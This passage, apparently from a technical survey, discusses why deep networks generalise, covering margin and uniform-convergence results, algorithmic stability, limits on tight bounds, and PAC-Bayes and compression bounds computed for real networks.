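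Here a near-maximal margin does not always guarantee generalisation. Glasgow and colleagues find two thresholds for κ. Every network with nearly the largest margin generalises when κ is above the lower threshold, given by an equation whose solution simplifies to 2^(1 + 2/h) − 4. Uniform convergence fails when κ is below the upper threshold, which is 4. For h = 1.5, these networks therefore generalise without uniform convergence when κ is between about 1.04 and 4.

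The lower threshold is the point at which two ways of using a hidden unit's weight give the same total response. Examples at μ₁ and −μ₁ both have label +1, but a unit that gives weight to μ₁ responds more strongly to the first cluster and more weakly to the second. A unit can therefore specialise in one cluster, using the signal and some junk, or put no weight on the signal and memorise the junk of both. With a fixed amount of weight, specialising gives a total response of (1 + 4/κ)^(h/2), and memorising gives 2 × (2/κ)^(h/2). A higher power h favours one strong response over two weak ones, so it lowers the threshold.

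Below the lower threshold, some networks with nearly the largest margin have a test error of exactly 1/2. Above it, the test error is at most e^(−1/(cσ²)) for a constant c, which is tiny when σ is small. Between the thresholds, one-sided uniform convergence bounds are vacuous, and bounds that fall as a power of the margin cannot go below a constant. The pair of distributions in this proof comes from swapping μ₁ and μ₂.

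Glasgow and colleagues describe this as the first proof, leaving aside networks that behave like linear models, that a neural network generalises where uniform convergence provably fails. However, the result does not cover ReLU units (h = 1), because both thresholds then equal 4 and the region between them vanishes. The theorems also assume that each cluster has no spread in the signal directions and that d is at least a constant times n.

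### Whether training reaches the largest margin

A guarantee for near-maximal margins explains a trained network only if training finds such margins. SGD does this for linear models on separable data, where it converges to the classifier with the largest margin. For networks, Glasgow and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li about homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. ReLU networks without bias terms are an example. Gradient descent on the unpenalised loss drives such a network towards a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem, where no small change in the weights gives a first-order improvement.

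*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* notes that the first-order conditions that define a stationary point do not distinguish global optima from local optima or saddle points. Convergence also happens only in the limit of infinite training, whereas practical training stops early. A near-maximal margin is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that deep networks reach one. Checking a particular network would require finding the largest margin its architecture allows, which is a hard optimisation problem.

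In the linear problem, Glasgow and colleagues can relax the margin requirement. Gradient descent from zero always returns a weighted sum of the training inputs. Memorising an example's junk therefore also adds its signal, so gradient descent cannot reach the classifier with reversed signal. For such weighted sums, the average training margin only needs to be of the same order as the largest possible margin. This covers SGD that stops early and gives some examples more weight than others. They have no equivalent result for the network.

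The results also bear on weight decay, which Nagarajan and Kolter had left open. Minimising the logistic loss with a weak penalty on squared weights leads to the largest-margin solution, and uniform convergence fails for that solution in these problems. A weight penalty cannot remove the memorised part here because memorising achieves the same margin with smaller weights than using the signal does. When κ is 0.25, reaching a margin of 1 takes a weight vector of length 0.5 with junk alone and of length 1 with the signal alone. In regression with noisy labels, by contrast, a penalty can prevent the predictor from fitting the noise.

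### Algorithmic stability

Stability theory bounds the generalisation gap without using margins. A learner is uniformly stable with value β if replacing any one training example changes its loss on any point by at most β. Its average generalisation gap is then at most β. To see why, let zᵢ be a training example and z a fresh one. Both come from the same distribution, so we can swap them without changing any averages. The average loss of the learned classifier on z therefore equals the average loss on zᵢ of a classifier trained with z in place of zᵢ. The two classifiers' training sets differ in only one example, so their losses on zᵢ differ by at most β.

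Guarantees that hold with high probability are harder to prove. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improve an older bound of order (β + 1/n)√n, which is vacuous once β reaches 1/√n, to order √(β + 1/n). Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, report that later work reached β + 1/√n, and prove that no general bound can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For n = 50,000 and β = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the three bounds are 2.2, 0.10 and 0.014.

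Stability avoids Nagarajan and Kolter's obstacle because it compares training sets that differ in one example, whereas their bad dataset changes every example. In their linear problem, replacing a training point removes its noise from the weights. The output times the label on that point falls from about 36 to about 4, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The average generalisation gap is therefore close to zero, although every two-sided uniform convergence bound is near 1. But finding the value of 4 takes the same calculation as finding the test error directly, so stability does not simplify the analysis here.

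Chatterjee and Zielinski turned to stability in response to the impossibility proof. They argue that gradient descent is stable when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, because then no single example matters much. They illustrate this with a linear model with six weights and four training examples. Each example has a private feature and a feature shared by all the examples, and either one predicts the label. The average gradient is four times larger for the shared feature than for each private one, so gradient descent from zero gives the shared feature a weight of 0.8 and each private feature a weight of 0.2. On a held-out example, the output is 0.8 times the correct label. Without the shared feature, the model fits the training set equally well, but its output on the held-out example is zero.

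With n examples, the shared feature has weight n/(n + 1), so removing one of a thousand examples changes the output on that example by only about 0.001. Without the shared feature, the output on the removed example drops from ±1 to 0 for any n. The same model and algorithm are therefore stable on one dataset and unstable on the other. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that any stability guarantee must depend on the data, since the same network can memorise random labels. For several common image networks, their measure of gradient similarity took very different values on real and random data.

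### Stability of deep ReLU networks that fit the data

Existing stability proofs for SGD in deep learning typically give vacuous bounds when the number of training steps far exceeds n, which is when networks reach zero training error. Many also require the learned weights to change little when one training example changes. This is unrealistic, because very different weights can compute the same function.

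The 2026 paper on minimum-norm networks avoids both problems by ignoring how training proceeds. It assumes that the learner returns the deep ReLU network with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training labels exactly. Stability then means that, for most training sets, replacement examples and test points, replacing one example changes the output by at most ε, where ε shrinks as n grows. The theorem has three main conditions:

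- Some network fits the data with a Frobenius norm of at most B in every layer, and B does not grow with n.
- One hidden layer of the learned network, layer k, has a weight matrix close to rank one.
- The part of the network below layer k is already stable, in the sense that the single number it sends along the main direction of layer k changes by at most ε.

For large enough n, the whole network is then also stable. The proof relies on the same rank-one bottleneck as the depth-independent bound of Golowich and colleagues. The layers above layer k receive a single number and can only multiply it by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. The network must output the exact label on the training examples, most of which do not change, and this fixes the constants. The number also cannot be close to zero on any training example, because the upper layers would then need large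 weights to turn it into a label of ±1, and the network would not have minimum norm.

The bound on the change in the output is the change in the lower part multiplied by a factor, which is 1 + 8B^(2L − k + 1) when layer k has exactly rank one and larger otherwise. With five layers, B = 2 and k = 4, the factor is 1,025. If changing one example changes the lower part by 1/√n, the bound on the change in the output falls to 0.1 only at about 105 million examples. Like the norm-based bounds, this guarantee weakens exponentially with depth unless B is close to 1.

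The paper also gives an example to show that the low-rank condition matters. A three-layer network of width two fits one positive and one negative point. Replacing the positive point (½, 0) with (¼, 0) leaves the lower part unchanged but raises the output at (½, 0) from 1 to 2. The example is limited, because the predicted class does not change and the example does not extend to larger training sets that contain both positive points. A ReLU network without bias terms must give (½, 0) twice the output of (¼, 0), so it cannot output 1 at both.

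Of the three conditions, the low-rank layer has the most independent support, from theory and from experiments on networks trained with gradient methods. The paper gives some experimental support for the stability of the lower layers but does not prove it, so the theorem reduces the stability of a deep network to that of its first layers without explaining why those should be stable. The theorem also assumes an idealised learner that finds the minimum-norm solution, which SGD need not do. Stability cannot fully explain generalisation, because some predictors that overfit benignly are not stable.

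### Limits on bounds that hold for every learner

The near-maximal margin theorems restrict both the learner and the data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether a bound can be tight without such restrictions. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every distribution.

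Their first result concerns bounds that depend only on the training set and the learned classifier. If the VC dimension of the class is large and at least 2n, no such bound can be uniformly tight, and any estimate of the test error will often be wrong by about 1/8 or more. To see why, take a set of points as large as the VC dimension, so that the class can label them in every possible way, and choose the true labels at random. Now compare two learners:

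- One always returns the same labelling, which happens to be the true one, and has a test error of 0.
- The other returns a random labelling that fits the training set. It guesses on at least half of the points, so its test error is about 1/4 or more.

The estimate can use only the training set and a labelling that fits it, and these look the same in both cases. An estimate of 1/8 is a compromise that is off by 1/8 in each case.

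This result appears to cover the 2017 theorem. The theorem's bound depends on the margins and the weights, and two learners that return the same labelling can also return the same weights. Gastpar and colleagues think the result covers spectral-norm bounds in general, though they acknowledge that others may disagree about which published bounds it applies to.

Half of the theorem's argument relies on a learner that is right by luck, and the labels have no relation to the inputs. As Gastpar and colleagues point out, the theorem therefore does not imply that any particular bound is loose for SGD on photographs. A bound that was small in that setting would be useful even if it were loose for a learner that guesses. The theorem does help to explain why Jiang and colleagues found so many loose bounds, since a bound that holds for every learner and distribution has to allow for the bad combinations.

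Gastpar and colleagues show that full knowledge of the algorithm is not always enough to give a good bound. In their example, inputs are lists of whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of the entries modulo 11. Any two different functions of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. The learner returns a function from a certain subset whenever one in that subset fits the training set. If the true function is in the subset, the learner tends to find it and has zero test error. If it is not, a function from the subset may still fit the training set, and the learner then gets 10/11 of new inputs wrong.

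It is often impossible to tell from the training set which case applies. For learners whose preferences form a linear space of the right dimension, no estimate can come within 0.45 of the test error more than about 60% of the time. Guessing 0 or 0.91 by coin toss succeeds half the time. There is thus a trade-off between learning some functions well and being able to verify that they have been learned well. The example is artificial, but neural networks can represent its two-label version, and SGD provably learns some of these functions with specially designed architectures.

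Gastpar and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models should state the distributions on which it is meant to be tight, or make explicit assumptions about the algorithm. Glasgow and colleagues do both. They assume that the data consist of a signal plus irrelevant noise, and that the learned solution has a near-maximal margin.

The follow-up paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), connects these limits to stability. It proves that learning algorithms whose inductive biases make them unstable have no tight generalization bounds over certain families of distributions. One version of the theorem applies only when the sample size n is at most a tenth of the square root of the VC dimension. For 50,000 examples, that means a VC dimension of at least 250 billion, so this version does not cover many ordinary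 networks. The paper lists the range between this threshold and a VC dimension comparable to n as an open problem.

In the other direction, they prove that a tight bound exists for any learner whose loss changes little when several training examples are removed. Intuitively, if we remove some examples, train on the rest, and measure the error on the removed ones, stability implies that the network trained on all the data has nearly the same error. This estimate depends only on the algorithm and the training set, so it meets the formal definition of a bound. But it is a validation set in another form, and Gastpar and colleagues had objected in 2023 that a validation set gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises. Such a bound would certify a stable network's accuracy without explaining why the network is stable.

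## Bounds below 1 computed for real networks

Gastpar and colleagues showed that no bound can be tight for every learner and every distribution, but a bound can still be small for a particular network on particular data. Researchers have computed such bounds since 2017. Most cover a network altered after training, by adding noise to its weights or by compressing it, so it is unclear how much they explain about the network that SGD produced.

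### Randomised networks on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first bounds below 1 for networks with many more weights than training examples. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. After training fully connected ReLU networks with SGD, they replaced each with a randomised network, which draws new weights from a Gaussian distribution for every prediction.

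The PAC-Bayes inequality bounds the test error of a network with noise added to its weights, using its training error and the KL divergence between its weight distribution and a prior fixed in advance. Neyshabur and colleagues chose the noise by a worst-case argument, whereas Dziugaite and Roy searched for it numerically. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, started from the SGD weights, and used gradient descent to adjust the mean and variance of every weight to minimise the bound.

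| Network | Weights | Test error of SGD network | Test error of randomised network | Bound for randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135% |

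In the first row, KL is 5,144. Dividing by n and adding the small logarithmic terms gives about 0.094. The randomised network misclassified 2.8% of the training images, so the inequality bounds its test error at 16.1%. The simpler square-root form of the bound would give about 25%.

The bounds grew only slowly with the number of weights. With random labels, the KL divergence was 39 times larger and the bound was vacuous, as it should be. Dziugaite and Roy suspect that SGD finds good solutions when many nearly equally good ones surround them, and the trained network lay well inside the region that the noise covered. But the guarantee covers only the randomised network, and they say that extending it to the original network "may require additional structure".

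### From a short description to a bound

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, built the prior from a compression scheme. A code fixed in advance turns each classifier into a string of bits, and a classifier with a b-bit string gets the weight 2^(−b). There are at most 2^b strings of length b, so the weights for any one length add up to at most 1. A further factor, also fixed in advance, keeps the total over all lengths at most 1 and loosens the bound very little.

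The bound for a finite class gives every classifier an equal share of the failure probability δ. Here each classifier gets a share in proportion to its weight. Using δ · 2^(−b) in Hoeffding's inequality gives, for all classifiers at once and leaving out the cost of the length factor,

test error ≤ training error + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The formula no longer contains the number of classifiers, so a classifier with a short description gets a small bound even if the class also contains classifiers that fit any labels.

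When the training error is zero, a sharper version is available. A fixed classifier with test error p gets all n training examples right with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 2^(−b) and ignoring δ gives

test error ≤ 1 − 2^(−b/n),

so the bound depends only on the number of bits per training example.

Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST. Stored at 32 bits per weight, the network takes 13.8 million bits, and the first formula gives a useless bound of 8.9. They removed all but 1.5% of the weights, rounded the remaining weights to values from a short list indexed with 4 bits, and encoded their positions. The compressed network took 8.1 KiB, about 66,000 bits or 1.1 bits per image. The sharper formula then gives a bound of 0.54 if it makes no training errors.

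Adding noise to the surviving weights lowers the bound further. If the network works equally well with slightly different weights, its description specifies them more precisely than necessary, and the PAC-Bayes calculation subtracts the excess. This saved 1.88 KiB and left an effective size of 6.23 KiB, or 0.85 bits per image. The formula then gives 0.45, and Zhou and colleagues report 0.46, which also allows for training errors. This bound covers a network that is both compressed and randomised.

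"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale" compresses a MobileNet, a network designed to be small, to an effective size of 350 KiB, or about 2.4 bits for each of the 1.2 million training images. The compressed, randomised network classified 65% of the training images correctly, and the bound on its error was 96.5%. Guessing among 1,000 categories gives an error of 99.9%, so the bound is only technically informative. The pruned network's error on held-out images was about 40%. The paper estimates that a sharp bound for a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would need an effective size of about 30 KiB.

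They also proved that, conversely, classifiers that overfit need long descriptions on average. An overfitted classifier does better on its training examples than on new ones, so its mistakes reveal which examples it has seen, and it must therefore store information about them. In an experiment, they trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. They could remove half of the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Beyond that point, training accuracy fell faster for the networks with more random labels. Compressed size therefore distinguishes networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones only at high compression.

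### Tighter compression bounds and language models

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed networks much further by restricting the weights to a low-dimensional linear subspace and rounding the coordinates. Their bound for LeNet-5 on MNIST was 11.6%. They argue that compression alone can explain many of the ways in which networks generalise.

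Later papers cite this work for very different CIFAR-10 bounds. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 58.2%, while *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives 16.6%. The most likely reason is the prior. Choosing it with part of the training data, and computing the bound on the rest, greatly shortens the description. Both bounds apply to the compressed network.

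Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, reports that some of these bounds shrink as networks grow, because larger networks can compress to smaller files after training. The spectral bounds increase with network size, and Nagarajan and Kolter had asked for bounds that do not grow with width.

The theory has to change in two ways to cover language models. Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, but a language model's loss on each token (a word or part of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, which has no upper limit. The inequality also requires independent samples, but the tokens in a document depend on each other. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2024) and Finzi and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems and obtained informative bounds for models with billions of weights, without compressing the models into a subspace.

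This is possible because the model can have very few bits per training example. A model with a billion 4-bit weights takes 4 billion bits, or 0.004 bits per token if it trains on a trillion tokens. As Wilson notes, language models are often not overparameterised, so these bounds avoid the difficulty that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues raised with a network that has thirty times as many weights as training examples.

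### Bounds for the trained network itself

A bound for an altered network g can be extended to the trained network f. When f makes a mistake, either g makes a mistake too or the two networks disagree. So the test error of f is at most the test error of g plus the fraction of new inputs on which f and g disagree. Measuring this disagreement requires extra inputs but no labels. *Bound to Disagree* uses a separately trained network as g. Göring and colleagues list its bound for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as 17.4%, against a test error of 5.8%.

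Göring and colleagues divide the training set into five parts and train five extra networks, each on four of the parts. For each image in the part left out, they find the training images whose last-hidden-layer signals are closest and let these neighbours vote on the label. The bound adds three error rates:

- how often the neighbours' vote is wrong,
- how often the vote disagrees with the network that produced the signals,
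- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, measured on unlabelled test images.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowing for sampling error brings the bound to 12.4%, and the test error was 4.3%.

This is a valid guarantee for an ordinary trained network, but there is a more direct way to get it. The sum of the first two rates limits the error of a network trained on four parts, and one can measure that error directly on the fifth part, where it cannot exceed the same sum. The method therefore amounts to using a validation set with a correction for stability, much like the estimate Gastpar and colleagues used to prove that stable learners have tight bounds.

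The three terms are more useful for diagnosis. In one experiment, Göring and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes images of the same class apart inside the network. Training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell towards chance. This is evidence that grouping images by class matters for generalisation, though the penalty may also have changed other properties of the networks.

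They also added Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet-18. At one noise level the network's accuracy fell to 67%, while the neighbours' vote still got 84% right. This suggests that bounds for randomised networks are loose partly because the last layer tolerates little noise, so the noise must be small and the KL divergence is large.

Other recent bounds relax the rule that the prior cannot depend on the data. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) uses differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the learned weights. A privately trained network can then supply the prior, and the resulting bounds are below 1 for deep networks on MNIST without requiring the weight matrices to have a special form. Ordinary SGD is not private, so this method requires a change to training. Than and Phan (2025) obtained bounds below 1 for unmodified networks using a partition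 of the data fixed in advance.

The table compares the main results. The figures for Lotfi and colleagues and *Bound to Disagree*, and the test error for LeNet-5, come from Göring and colleagues' comparison.

| Source | Network and data | What the bound covers | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | One hidden layer of 600 units, two-class MNIST | Randomised network | 16.1% | 3.4% |
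| Zhou and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | Compressed and randomised network | 46% | About 1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, ImageNet | Compressed and randomised network | 96.5% | About 40% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | Compressed network | 11.6% | About 1% |
| *Bound to Disagree* | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Trained network, through a surrogate | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Trained network, through held-out data | 12.4% | 4.3% |
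| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Trained network, through held-out data | 44.6% | 19.4% |

### A bound from the features that a network uses

A code-length bound counts the full description of a classifier, even when a huge number of neighbouring classifiers behave almost identically. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Shaojie Li and Yunbei Xu, replaces the prior weight of the single classifier with the prior weight of everything near it. The pointwise dimension of a classifier at scale ε is the logarithm of 1 over the total prior weight of all classifiers whose losses are within ε of its own. Suppose a classifier has weight 2^(−1000) and 2^900 classifiers of equal weight lie within ε. Its cost then falls from 1,000 bits to 100. With high probability every classifier satisfies

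gap ≤ C × ( ε + √( pointwise dimension at scale ε / n ) ),

plus a small term for the failure probability. Each classifier can use the ε that suits it best.

To estimate this dimension for a deep network, Li and Xu write the difference between two networks' outputs as an exact sum with one term per layer. In each term only that layer's weight matrix differs, and it acts on the features, meaning the signals that the trained network sends into the layer. A change to the matrix therefore matters only in the directions that those features occupy. Let hᵢ be the width of layer i, with h₀ the number of inputs, and let rᵢ be the effective dimension of the features entering layer i, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. About hᵢrᵢ numbers describe what the layer does to those directions. Another hᵢ₋₁rᵢ or so describe the directions themselves, which the prior cannot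 know in advance. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

gap ≤ √( (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁) rᵢ ).

The factors by which later layers can stretch an error appear only inside a logarithm, as terms of the form ln(1 + x). Replacing ln(1 + x) with the larger x gives back a bound with a product of spectral norms. If x is a million, the logarithm is about 14, so the new bound can be exponentially smaller. The improvement depends on the features having only a few strong directions.

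Li and Xu calculated the sum, with its logarithms, for ten-layer networks on MNIST and for ResNets on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Weights | VC dimension estimate | Li and Xu's dimension | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 930 million | 64 million | 2.1 points |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 21 billion | 48 million | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 269,000 | 67 million | 8.8 million | 7.5 points |
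| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million | 5.8 points |

Their dimension falls as the networks grow, while the VC estimate rises steeply. On MNIST, the 2017 spectral bound was between about 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶. The new bound is also above 1. Before constants, the square root of the dimension divided by n is about 28 for the widest MNIST network and 7 for ResNet-110.

The trend is also less clear than it appears in the table. On MNIST the measured gap shows no consistent trend with width. For the ResNets, the calculation used random sketches of the feature matrices, which cap each effective rank at one eighth of the layer's dimension. Every layer reported for ResNet-20 is at the cap, so the true effective ranks may be larger. The effective rank of the input layer fell from 384 in ResNet-20 to 0 in ResNet-56. Both networks received the same images, so the fall cannot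 come from learned features and must reflect the scale below which the calculation ignores small directions.

The experiments also rely on a condition that Li and Xu have not proved, and they pose its proof for deep networks as an open problem. Their unconditional theorem uses the features of the whole data distribution, which is unknown, as well as those of the training set. To compute the bound from the training set alone, they assume that features of new inputs are not much stronger than those of the training inputs in the directions the training features occupy, and are too weak to count in all other directions. They assume this for every setting of the weights in the class, every layer and every scale. Their calculation also uses products of spectral norms in place of the true stretching factors and treats the ResNets as fully connected networks.

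Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example also limits Li and Xu's pointwise bound. Li and Xu present the pointwise approach as a move beyond uniform convergence, because each network has its own complexity instead of sharing the worst value in the class. This improves on worst-case complexity, but the inequality still holds for all networks at once, and in both directions, since the theorem applies equally to 1 minus the loss. In the linear example, reversing the noise in the training set S to form the bad dataset S′ leaves the eigenvalues of the feature matrix and the norm of the weights unchanged, and the bound depends only on these. The bound for the classifier f_S therefore has the same value on S as on S′, where f_S gets every example wrong, so that value must be close to 1 for most training sets.

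### Whether a bound on an altered network explains the original

Wilson argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", because theorists already had the tools they needed. In his view, a model with an enormous class of functions can still generalise if it has a soft preference for simple ones. His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that rises with the order of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. Code-length and PAC-Bayes bounds describe this behaviour, while VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise the size of the class.

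The opposite view, still held in 2026, is that Nagarajan and Kolter's paper ended the attempt to explain deep learning with generalisation bounds. The bounds developed after the random-label experiment grew with the size of the training set when they should have shrunk, and in some problems no better uniform bound exists. On this view, a successful explanation must use much more information about the algorithm and the data than weight norms provide, and nobody has found one.

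The linear example is a good test of both positions because the code-length bound is itself a uniform convergence bound. The union bound makes it hold for all classifiers at once, and replacing δ with δ/2 makes it two-sided. With 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.2, the bound for f_S must therefore be at least 0.99 for at least 60% of training sets. For those sets, any code fixed in advance needs at least about 2,800 bits to describe f_S, or nearly three bits per example, so no choice of code gives a useful bound. Without its noise weights, the classifier takes almost no bits to describe, and its bound is about 0.03.

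The short description of the altered classifier does not show that the noise weights are harmless on new inputs, so the bound only partly explains why the original classifier generalises. This counts against Wilson's claim that existing bounds already account for generalisation. Code-length bounds do apply to ordinary trained networks, as he says, but they are vacuous for an uncompressed image network.

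Wilson replies to the objection about unrealistic compression that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that compressibility is informative about generalisation. The first point relies on held-out data, which shows that both networks work but does not explain why the original does. The second point is stronger, because training a network and then compressing it is a learning method, and a code-length bound explains why that method generalises when the compressed network is small and fits the data.

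This does not explain why training finds networks that compress so well, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. He doubts that SGD is the main cause, because gradient descent on the whole training set works nearly as well for large ResNets, and even drawing weights at random until the loss is low can give competitive results. He suggests that solutions that generalise occupy far more of the space of weights than those that do not.

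Bounds below 1 now exist for real networks on real images, including some for the trained network itself, so the pessimistic view is too strong as well. The impossibility proof concerns distributions chosen to make uniform convergence fail. Several theorems also extend a compression bound to the original network, including the result of Grønlund and colleagues and the one in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019), by Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura. But the two bounds for trained networks in the table above rely on extra data to measure agreement between the original network and its substitute, rather than proving from the training set that they agree on new inputs.
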